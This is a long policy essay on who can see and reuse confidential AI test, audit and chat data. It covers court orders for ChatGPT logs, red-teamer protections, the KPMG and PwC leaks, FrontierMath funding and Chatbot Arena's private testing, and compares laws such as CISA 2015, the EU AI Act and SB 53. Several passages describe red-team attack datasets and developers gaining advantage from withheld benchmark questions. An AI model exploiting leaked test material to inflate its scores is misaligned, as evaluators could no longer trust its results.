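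OpenAI's discretion over reporting users to police came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Police alleged that Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI confirmed that its filters had detected her account in June 2025 and a reviewer had then examined it. The company closed the account but did not call the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that several employees had urged managers to alert the police.

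OpenAI banned a user's account in June but later found that she had a second one. The company promised to alert police to credible threats even if a user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The Logic quotes OpenAI as saying it would now refer the account it banned in June to police.

A lower threshold also leads to more harmless people being reported to the police. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its filter flags 90 of them and one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 harmless people. If reviewers keep 80 of the 90 planners and clear 99% of the harmless users, the police receive 80 real cases and 100 mistaken ones. If looser instructions lead reviewers to keep 85 planners but clear only 95% of the harmless users, the police receive 85 real cases and 500 mistaken ones.

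Identifying five more attackers might justify the change, because each could kill several people. But the 400 more people flagged by mistake may face a visit from armed officers or a lasting police file over a novel, a dark joke or an unannounced safety test. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders work out its real error rate.

### Warrants and court orders for chat logs

Police can also ask the company for user data. In its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to handing over such data only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators were pursuing the operator of a child-abuse site, who had mentioned some harmless ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. They asked OpenAI who had typed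 them, which shows how an unusual prompt can identify a person.

Private lawsuits have affected far more users. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for text from their articles. On May 13, 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output that it would otherwise delete, including conversations users had deleted. The requirement to save new output ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep much of what it had already stored.

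In November the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The judges thought that removing identifying details and limiting the publishers' use of the logs by court order were enough protection. A judge can enforce the limits on use, but removing identifying details is a weaker safeguard because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in the conversations themselves.

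When a copyright case forces a company to keep conversations, a prosecutor with a warrant could also ask for them. No one has publicly shown that this happened with the logs OpenAI saved for the publishers, but deleting a conversation in the summer of 2025 would not have prevented it.

### What testers learn about their own data

Red-teamers often sign agreements that protect the developer's secrets, such as the non-disclosure terms that OpenAI required members of its Red Teaming Network to accept. Public accounts contain less about what the organisers owe the testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the online exercise from which the organisers chose red-teamers for the Arlington event. Any adult living in the United States could take part, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make AI systems give harmful diet advice, invent travel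 plans and reveal film endings. The paper covers recruitment and tasks, but not who could read participants' prompts or how long anyone would keep them. The organisers may have explained this at enrolment.

Published datasets can expose more about testers than the testers expect. In 2022 Anthropic released almost 39,000 attacks that 324 paid workers had made on its models. It replaced their names with arbitrary numbers so that researchers could study differences between attackers. Anyone who downloads the dataset can use these numbers to gather one worker's attacks, some of them repugnant. Connecting the attacks to a name would take outside information, such as other writing in the same distinctive style or the worker's own account of the job.

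A developer may close the accounts of independent testers, who have no contract with it, or sue them for breaking its terms. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to do either to researchers acting in good faith. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racism or advice on poisons, and it does not bind state prosecutors.

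Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime, because the tester may create the material. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers run such tests lawfully. American testers had no equivalent exemption at the time, so developers there had to rely on less direct checks.

Testers can also get permission by giving up their anonymity. In February 2026 OpenAI began offering security specialists fewer refusals on hacking questions if they verified their identity. This makes the company less likely to mistake a specialist for a criminal, but it creates a list of people who have asked for help with hacking.

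None of these protections would stop a court from ordering a company to produce a tester's prompts. Health researchers in the United States have a stronger protection, the Certificate of Confidentiality, which the National Institutes of Health issues. With limited exceptions, it bars them from giving a court names or other identifying information without the participant's consent. A certificate might cover volunteers in a laboratory trial of AI assistance, but probably not a freelancer whom a developer pays to attack a chatbot.

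## Commercial reuse by auditors, contractors and developers

Companies also hold confidential test and audit information about one another, and they can profit from it even if no government is interested in it. A developer that sees the questions before a test can prepare its model for them and advertise the higher score. A company that learns which of its files an inspector will open can tidy only those. Someone who has read an inspector's notes on a rival knows what to criticise when pitching to the rival's customers. Anyone with a description of a software flaw can sell it to the software's maker or to an attacker.

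People who misuse such information usually had a right to see it or got it from someone who did. The best-documented examples come from accounting, where regulators and a parliament obtained the emails involved.

### KPMG and the secret inspection list

American companies that sell shares to the public must have outside auditors check their accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors. Each year it inspects some of each large audit firm's audits, and it keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. Its 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before.

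KPMG responded partly by hiring one of the inspectors, Brian Sweet. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order from the US securities regulator in which the firm admitted the facts, describes how Sweet, who had worked on the board's team for KPMG, left in 2015 with copies of the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the topics inspectors would focus on and the criteria for choosing audits. He testified that a senior partner, David Middendorf, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. The list came too late for KPMG to change its files, most of which it had already locked. But Sweet passed the selection criteria to a consultant that KPMG was paying to predict the next year's choices.

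In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, an inspector still at the board, learned that he had missed a promotion. He called Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had also moved to KPMG, and read her the names of 13 clients on the new list. KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits, but staff could still edit the papers because auditors then had 45 days to assemble their final files. Senior staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. They told colleagues that the work was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

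Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked the money banks set aside for bad loans. In 2016 they made no such criticism and called two of the audits they reviewed unusually good. After KPMG reported the scheme, the board inspected its audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six. The comparison is rough, because the banks were different and KPMG also had a legitimate programme to improve the same work. Still, anyone who saw only the first results would have thought KPMG had solved the problem.

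Wada passed on 47 names in February 2017, while those audits were still under way. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". Sweet then warned a partner about a coming inspection, and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the board.

When a KPMG partner was trying to win a Spanish bank's business, Sweet also sent him the board's confidential criticisms of another firm's audit of a different Spanish bank. Sweet did this deliberately, while Charnock and colleagues worry that an AI auditor may pass one company's secrets to another by accident.

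KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating on its internal training exams, and agreed to hire an independent consultant, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved.

The criminal cases eventually collapsed. *Law360*'s *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec* reports that a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud and conspiracy in March 2019, and that the judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Wire fraud means using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property, so the case depended on the inspection list being the board's property.

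In December 2022 the federal appeals court for New York decided *United States v. Blaszczak*, a case about people who traded shares on leaks from a government health agency. The court held that an agency's unpublished plans for regulation are neither "property" nor a "thing of value" under the fraud and theft laws at issue, according to Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Nixes Theory of Insider Trading on Confidential Government Agency Information*. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved the inspection list was property, and in December 2023 the court sent the KPMG case back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The trial judge also threw out the convictions of Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

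The rulings did not undo KPMG's penalty, which was based on professional rules. But if an employee of the US government's AI testing centre told a developer which hacking tasks its next model would face, the rulings would make it hard for prosecutors in New York to treat the leak as wire fraud. The same leak might be fraud if the test plan belonged to a private evaluator, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a newspaper's unpublished business information was its property.

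### PwC Australia and the tax briefings

Governments also share confidential plans with the firms they consult. In 2013 Australia's Treasury sought expert advice on planned laws to stop multinational companies from shifting profits abroad. Peter Collins, a partner at PwC Australia, signed a confidentiality agreement that December and attended confidential briefings as Treasury developed the laws, according to the Australian Senate's *PwC*. He shared what he learned with colleagues, and the firm used it to win clients and help them avoid the new rules.

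The main law took effect on January 1, 2016. By April the tax office had noticed companies avoiding it. The Australian Senate's *Timeline of events relevant to the committee's inquiry into the PwC matter* shows that Collins signed a second confidentiality agreement that month and a third in February 2018.

The public learned of the breach only in January 2023, when Neil Chenoweth reported it in the *Australian Financial Review*. That May the regulator of tax advisers gave Parliament emails showing how many PwC staff had been involved, and the Treasury referred the case to the federal police, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Examination of PwC Australia's Ethical Soundness* (2025). A Senate committee concluded that Collins and other partners had wanted to "aggressively monetise" the information and had put A$180 million of tax a year at risk (Needs, 2023, *PwC partners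 held no regard for their obligation to confidentiality*). The amount lost may be much smaller.

PwC Australia sold its government consulting business for A$1 in 2023. Its chief executive later told senators the firm no longer advised government, according to The Nightly's *PwC executives accused of 'thumbing nose at parliament' in Senate inquiry*. Losing that work did the firm more commercial harm than anything in the confidentiality agreements, but the loss came about seven years after the breach.

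A consultant who helped a government set the threshold for testing AI models would hold similar information. Developers just above the threshold would pay to learn how to fall just below it. No such case is publicly known in AI testing.

### Flaw reports sold a second time

HackerOne runs programmes that pay independent researchers bounties for reporting software flaws to companies. One of its employees had access to the reports between April 4 and June 23, 2022, and contacted seven customers outside the platform, according to The Stack (2022). TechRadar's *HackerOne employee stole bug reports and collected the bounties* reports that the employee anonymously presented the researchers' findings as new and sometimes collected a bounty for them.

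On June 22 a customer told HackerOne that one of these reports looked suspiciously like one it already had. Researchers often find the same flaw independently, but this customer doubted that this was a coincidence. HackerOne investigated and fired the employee. The original researchers kept their bounties, and the company planned better logging of staff activity, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*.

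The HackerOne employee was caught because they sold the flaws to companies that already had the original reports. A criminal buyer would have had no reason to complain, so the case is weak evidence of how often insiders sell flaws to attackers.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Hard test questions are valuable to AI developers because they show whether a new training method works. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems it had paid mathematicians to write. The writers signed secrecy agreements, and many people assumed no AI company would see the problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. That day, Epoch's paper publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time.

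The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained the next month that the problem writers had not known who was paying. Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 still in preparation. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement. The secrecy agreements had therefore kept the problems from every developer except OpenAI.

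Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in a reply to the post that there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Readers urged him to get it in writing, but one of the mathematicians doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept even a written promise.

Other readers pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the problems. It can test many small experimental models on them, see which training methods produce the best scores, and use those methods for the next large model. An outside evaluator who tests only the finished model gives the developer much less guidance. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders cannot verify this.

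Epoch withheld part of the set so that it could check for signs of cheating. The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still see the text of the 50 withheld problems and lack only the solutions. For Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch later withheld both the text and the solutions of 20 of the original 48 problems, and OpenAI could see the other 28 with their solutions. The results below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

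| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

A model that had memorised the solutions should score higher in the third column than in the fourth. Only one of the three comparisons shows this pattern, and Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant. This is good evidence against crude cheating by these two models. It cannot rule out the subtler benefit, because a better training method would raise both scores.

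Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch kept sole ownership of a newer set of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, anyone may buy the programs that check answers to these problems, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the set launched in July 2026. This arrangement is fairer to rivals, but a buyer can still use the programs to guide its research.

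Tests of dangerous knowledge have the same problem, which is one reason SecureBio holds back its virology questions.

### Private scores at Chatbot Arena

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Developers advertise their rankings, which investors and journalists follow.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025.

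When a developer publishes only its best score, that score partly reflects luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and chance in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The copies would average the model's true score, but the best of them would typically score about 20 points above it. Real versions differ in quality, so the highest scorer is probably a better model as well as a luckier one. New votes are needed to estimate how much of its lead is due to chance.

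Private testing also gives developers data about what visitors ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

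The site's operators disputed the paper. They said that any developer could test models before release, under a policy they had published, and that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which would correct a lucky score. They also objected that an AI system grades ArenaHard, so the 112% figure is not direct evidence about human votes, and that open models had received about 41% of the data.

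The last objection is mostly about presentation, since the paper's own figures for the two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%. The objection to ArenaHard is stronger, because the experiment did not measure how far a model would climb the actual leaderboard. New votes correct for luck, but a developer still keeps the data it collected while testing 27 versions. Some of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and competes with the companies they criticise, as they acknowledge.

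Meta advertised a high LMArena ranking for an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and allow each developer perhaps three private versions at a time. A similar rule would suit safety tests, because a developer that could privately repeat a test of dangerous abilities would be tempted to publish only the lowest score.

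Chatbot Arena began as a university project. Its operators formed a company, which raised $100 million in 2025 and began selling evaluations to some of the developers it ranks. Visitors still vote for free.

### Scale AI and the sale of a data host

A company that holds its customers' secrets can also come under the influence of a competitor of those customers. Scale AI hired people to write and label training data for most of the leading developers. It also evaluated models, and in early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose it as an outside evaluator. The instructions a customer gave Scale's workers could reveal which abilities the customer was trying to improve.

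In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Within days Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also pulling back. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI then confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, a process that had begun before the deal.

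Scale said it remained committed to protecting customers' data. There is no public evidence that Meta received any of it. The customers seem to have left because they thought Meta could get their data, or because they did not want to fund a company half-owned by a rival.

Scale's contracts are not public, but ordinary commercial terms would have given its customers limited protection. A change-of-control clause lets a customer end a contract when someone takes over the supplier, but it often defines control as more than half the votes, and Meta's shares carried no votes. A clause against assignment stops a supplier from transferring the contract to another company, but Scale remained the party to its contracts after the deal.

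Confidentiality clauses can give less protection after the company that received the information is sold. Many let the recipient share information with its "affiliates", a term that may cover a new owner as soon as the deal closes. Some agreements also contain a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember. A manager who moved to the new owner could therefore take a lot of knowledge with them without breaching the agreement.

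In the hypothetical hacking test, the evaluator kept the developer's system prompt, the transcripts and the steps for getting past the model's safeguards. If a rival developer bought 49% of the evaluator, the first developer could refuse to send more work, but it would have to trust the evaluator to delete the files it already had. A better contract would treat any stake held by another developer as a change of control, require notice before the sale, let the customer verify the deletion and bar the evaluator from sharing files with a new owner. Independence rules for auditors could also prohibit the purchase.

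### Test information shared between competitors

Developers can also help protect one another's users by sharing test information, because a method that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their models. Developers outside the forum do not automatically get this information.

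Safety information is hard to separate from commercial information. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. *Wired* reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with OpenAI's models on coding and writing as well as safety. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish that work from competitive research.

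Competition law also makes it harder for developers to share test results, because it forbids companies to agree to compete less, and exchanging sensitive information can be evidence of such an agreement. Suppose three developers share the hacking scores of their unreleased models. Each can patch the weaknesses that the others found, but each also learns how far ahead or behind it is, and the leader may decide to wait a few months or raise its prices. If all three agreed to hold back any model above a certain score, the public might be safer, but customers would have less choice and the threshold might disadvantage a smaller rival.

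Carmakers have used technical cooperation to hold back safety improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced smog, and they settled without admitting the charge. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three companies had the technology to do so, and their regular meetings to discuss it assured each of them that the others would not use it. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

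In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about hacking threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. A 2015 law protects companies that share such information and exempts the sharing from competition law, for as long as Congress keeps the law in force. Those protections suit a warning about an attack on a model, but they fit poorly with a score showing how much an unreleased model helps with biology. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less advice about uncertain cases.

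Developers could reduce the risk by sharing only what a competitor needs to fix a problem, such as the method of an attack and the repair that stopped it. An independent body could receive the scores of unreleased models and tell other developers only that a danger exists. The exchange should exclude launch dates and prices. The hardest case is a warning that a new ability has appeared, because other developers need the warning to prepare but would also learn from it what a competitor has just achieved.

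## Legal limits on use

The criminal cases over KPMG's leaked inspection lists collapsed because prosecutors could not show that the lists were property. Theft and fraud laws protect test data poorly, so a legislature that wants to prevent its reuse has to pass a specific rule. Congress has done this for census answers, reports of software flaws and records of medical mistakes. Newer AI laws deal mainly with disclosure and do much less to restrict use.

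### Four legal devices

In the hypothetical hacking test, a government institute receives a report describing a flaw in a file-transfer program. Four legal tools could control what happens to that report.

| Device | What it controls | Effect on the flaw report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rule | Whom the holder may tell | The institute's staff cannot give it to a journalist | The institute can act on it |
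| Use restriction | What the holder may do | An agency cannot break into networks with it | Others may read it, unless a secrecy rule also applies |
| Evidentiary privilege | What a court can demand or hear | A hacked company cannot get it for a lawsuit | Anyone who has it can use it outside the courtroom |
| Immunity | Whom a court can punish or hold liable | Nobody can sue the evaluator for reporting the flaw | Everyone can still read it and use it |

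One statute often combines several kinds of legal limits, and a company that sees the word "confidential" can easily overestimate its protection. For example, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests lets an agency refuse to give a record to the public. By itself, it does not stop the agency from passing the record to another agency, obeying a subpoena (a legal demand for documents) or acting on what it has read.

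A useful comparison of the laws covers whom each one binds, which uses it bars, what happens when a court or another agency seeks the information, and who can sue over misuse.

| Law | Whom it binds | Uses it bars | Courts and other agencies | Who can sue over misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census statute | Census and Commerce Department staff | Everything except statistics | Refused | Nobody expressly; prosecutors can charge staff |
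| 2015 cyber-sharing law | Governments that receive the information | Anything outside a fixed list; most regulation | Agencies can share it for listed purposes | Nobody expressly |
| Infrastructure information law, 2002 | Officials who receive it | Unrelated purposes; direct use in civil suits | Open to criminal investigators and Congress | Nobody |
| Patient safety law, 2005 | Hospitals and those they report to | Use as evidence; punishing staff who report | Refused, with narrow exceptions | Staff punished for reporting |
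| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission, national authorities, their experts | None expressly, but they must delete data after use | Authorities can exchange it | The developer, in EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, lightly | None | Officials can pass reports on | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly developers | No general bar | No general bar | Nobody |

### Census answers

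Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, is the strictest law in the table. Census staff may use people's answers only for statistics. They may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, or let anyone except sworn staff see an individual return. An employee who unlawfully discloses answers faces up to five years in prison. Because the law restricts use as well as disclosure, the Commerce Secretary could not lawfully tell the bureau's own staff to search the returns for tax evasion, even if the answers stayed within the bureau.

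The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982). Local governments that disputed their 1980 census counts had sought the bureau's address lists, one through a freedom-of-information request and another through a lawsuit, and the Court unanimously refused both. In 2010 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks, did not override census secrecy.

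In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a paper company's own copies of its census forms, because the statute protected only the Census Bureau's copies. Congress extended the protection to copies that companies kept the next year. AI developers also keep copies of nearly everything they give evaluators, so a law that covered only the evaluators' files would offer little protection.

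Title 13 is weakest on enforcement. It gives people no express right to sue if the Census Bureau misuses their answers, so they would have to rely on general administrative law or on the government prosecuting its own staff. Under US tax law, by contrast, a taxpayer can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure. Congress can also change the census confidentiality rules, as it did in 1942.

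### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to covering what AI testers find. It protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators", a term that includes software flaws. The report on the file-transfer program would probably qualify if the evaluator sent it to the government so that someone could fix the flaw. A record of how to make a chatbot explain a poison probably would not qualify, because the definition concerns threats to computer systems. A model's score on a biology test would not qualify either.

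The statute lets federal agencies use the information they receive only to protect computers, identify threats and flaws, respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, protect children, and pursue certain crimes, such as computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. No government at any level may use the information to regulate the lawful activities of the companies that share it, although governments may draw on it when writing rules about the security of computer systems.

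These limits apply to the Defense Department, which receives shared information and includes the NSA. An NSA hacker who used the reported flaw to read a foreign ministry's email would not be protecting a computer, so on a plain reading the Act forbids this. A government lawyer might have a stronger argument for allowing the hack if the target were a criminal's server, since breaking in could stop an attack. The restriction covers only the information a company supplied. If the NSA's own staff had found the same flaw, they could use it, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the flaw came from them or from the company.

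Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, must review compliance every two years. But the Act gives nobody an express right to sue an agency that breaks the limits, and it gives immunity to companies that share information as it allows. The Act does not protect a company's own copy of the information from a court order. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns companies considering Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, that someone might later subpoena the data they share, and advises them to check that the Act covers it.

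The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and two extensions then kept it in force until September 30, 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by an American non-profit. In summer 2026, the Senate included a further extension in its stopgap funding bill, while the House left it out. The package extended the Act to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The president signed it on September 2, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

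The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, and that 35 business associations urged Congress on November 1 to keep that clause. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the bill. Negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding bill to last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, but it would renew the Act only if Congress added a clause to do so.

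If the Act lapsed, it would still protect information that companies had already shared, but new reports would not get the immunity, the freedom-of-information exemption or the limits on use. A company could have these protections for a flaw it reported on December 11 but not for one it reported on December 12.

### Infrastructure weaknesses and hospital mistakes

Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, the operator of a power grid or water system can send the government details of its weaknesses with a written statement claiming protection. Once CISA accepts the material as "protected critical infrastructure information", officials may not release it under freedom-of-information law or use it for unrelated purposes. If the operator submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the operator's consent. An official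 who knowingly discloses it unlawfully can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

The Act allows officials to use the material for analysis, warning and any "other informational purpose" related to infrastructure, and in criminal investigations. Its restriction covers only using a submission "directly", so a regulator could treat the submission as a lead and then collect the same facts through its own powers, which the Act preserves. Congress expressly ruled out private lawsuits to enforce the Act.

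The Act also does little to restrict disclosure of the operator's original files. Santa Clara County in California obtained the federal designation for its digital map data, then cited the designation to refuse a request for the map. In 2009 a state appeals court ordered the county to release the data because the Act restricts officials who receive protected information from the federal government, and the county had supplied the data to the government.

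The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 relies mainly on privilege. A hospital can analyse its mistakes and send the analysis to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies reports from many hospitals. Courts, regulators and professional disciplinary bodies cannot then demand the analysis or admit it as evidence, except in a few cases. For example, a judge can allow its use in a criminal case, but only after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere. The law also makes the analysis confidential and bars a hospital from punishing an employee for reporting in good faith. It does not otherwise restrict what the hospital does with its own analysis.

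The privilege for patient safety analysis puts injured patients at a disadvantage, because the analysis may explain what went wrong better than their medical records do. Congress limited this harm by leaving medical records, and reports kept separately from the safety system, outside the privilege. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ordered a hospital to give an injured patient's family incident reports that state law required it to keep. The court held that the hospital could not make the reports privileged by putting them into its patient safety system.

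A similar privilege for AI developers would let a red team write frankly about why a safeguard failed without worrying that opposing lawyers would use its notes in court. Under the Florida court's reasoning, the privilege would not cover an incident report that a state required. It also would not stop a government tester from using the same notes to attack other systems, since the notes don't have to be admissible in court to be useful in an attack.

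### The EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code, the integrity of investigations and national security. They may request only strictly necessary data, which they must secure and then delete once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

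That makes Article 78 mainly a secrecy rule. The duty to delete implies that the purpose matters, but the article does not expressly forbid an authority to use the data for something else before deleting it. A 2003 EU regulation is clearer, providing that information collected in competition investigations shall be "used only for the purpose for which it was acquired". Another part of the AI Act instead requires national market regulators to report information that may interest competition authorities.

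The gap has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models and demand information from them. It can start with an informal dialogue and then send a formal request, which must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model and its source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission to announce its requests, so the public may not hear about the early ones.

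If the Commission requested hacking scores to check a developer's safety measures, that stated purpose would give the developer a good argument that the Commission should delete the scores instead of letting officials use them to plan subsidies for European AI companies. An express restriction on use would make the developer's case much clearer. It would still not cover everything officials learned, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that the Commission may open a new investigation into something it happened to discover during an earlier one.

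Article 78 of the EU AI Act leaves existing duties to share information in place, including those under national criminal law. The Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have adequate confidentiality agreements with them. The Act leaves national security to member states, so national law would govern how an intelligence service uses a file it lawfully obtained.

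Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions and claim damages in the EU's courts, and one man has already won a claim over a breach of confidence. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Roche, gave the Commission evidence that Roche was breaking competition law. The Commission later gave Roche copies of documents that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested and convicted him. In 1985, more than a decade later, the Court held the Commission liable for half of his losses. He could sue only because he knew that the Commission had exposed him.

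### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The Act exempts these reports from the state's public records law, but that exemption does not by itself block a subpoena.

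California's SB 53 allows state officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but the Act does not limit what recipients may do with the reports. If California sent the federal government a report because it described a model's dangerous new hacking ability, SB 53 would not stop the NSA from using the report to decide which model to acquire.

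Only the attorney general can sue developers for breaking the main reporting rules. Employees can go to court if a developer retaliates against them for raising concerns, but the Act doesn't let employees or developers sue over an official's reuse of a report.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Like California's law, it focuses on what developers must disclose and places no general restriction on how officials use the reports. The state attorney general enforces the Act, and members of the public cannot sue under it.

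These choices make sense for laws meant to expose developers to scrutiny, and a rule that kept California from warning other governments could lead to deaths. But both states could have allowed such warnings and still forbidden recipients to use the reports for hacking or commercial advantage. A state law would bind a federal agency to that condition only if the agency agreed to it.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

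Developers have good reason to want their test data kept secret, but that secrecy can also hide what officials do. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models by August 1, 2026, and did not publish it. Six days later Protect Democracy requested records from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms for joining Gold Eagle and the legal authority for both programmes, but not for the classified benchmarks.

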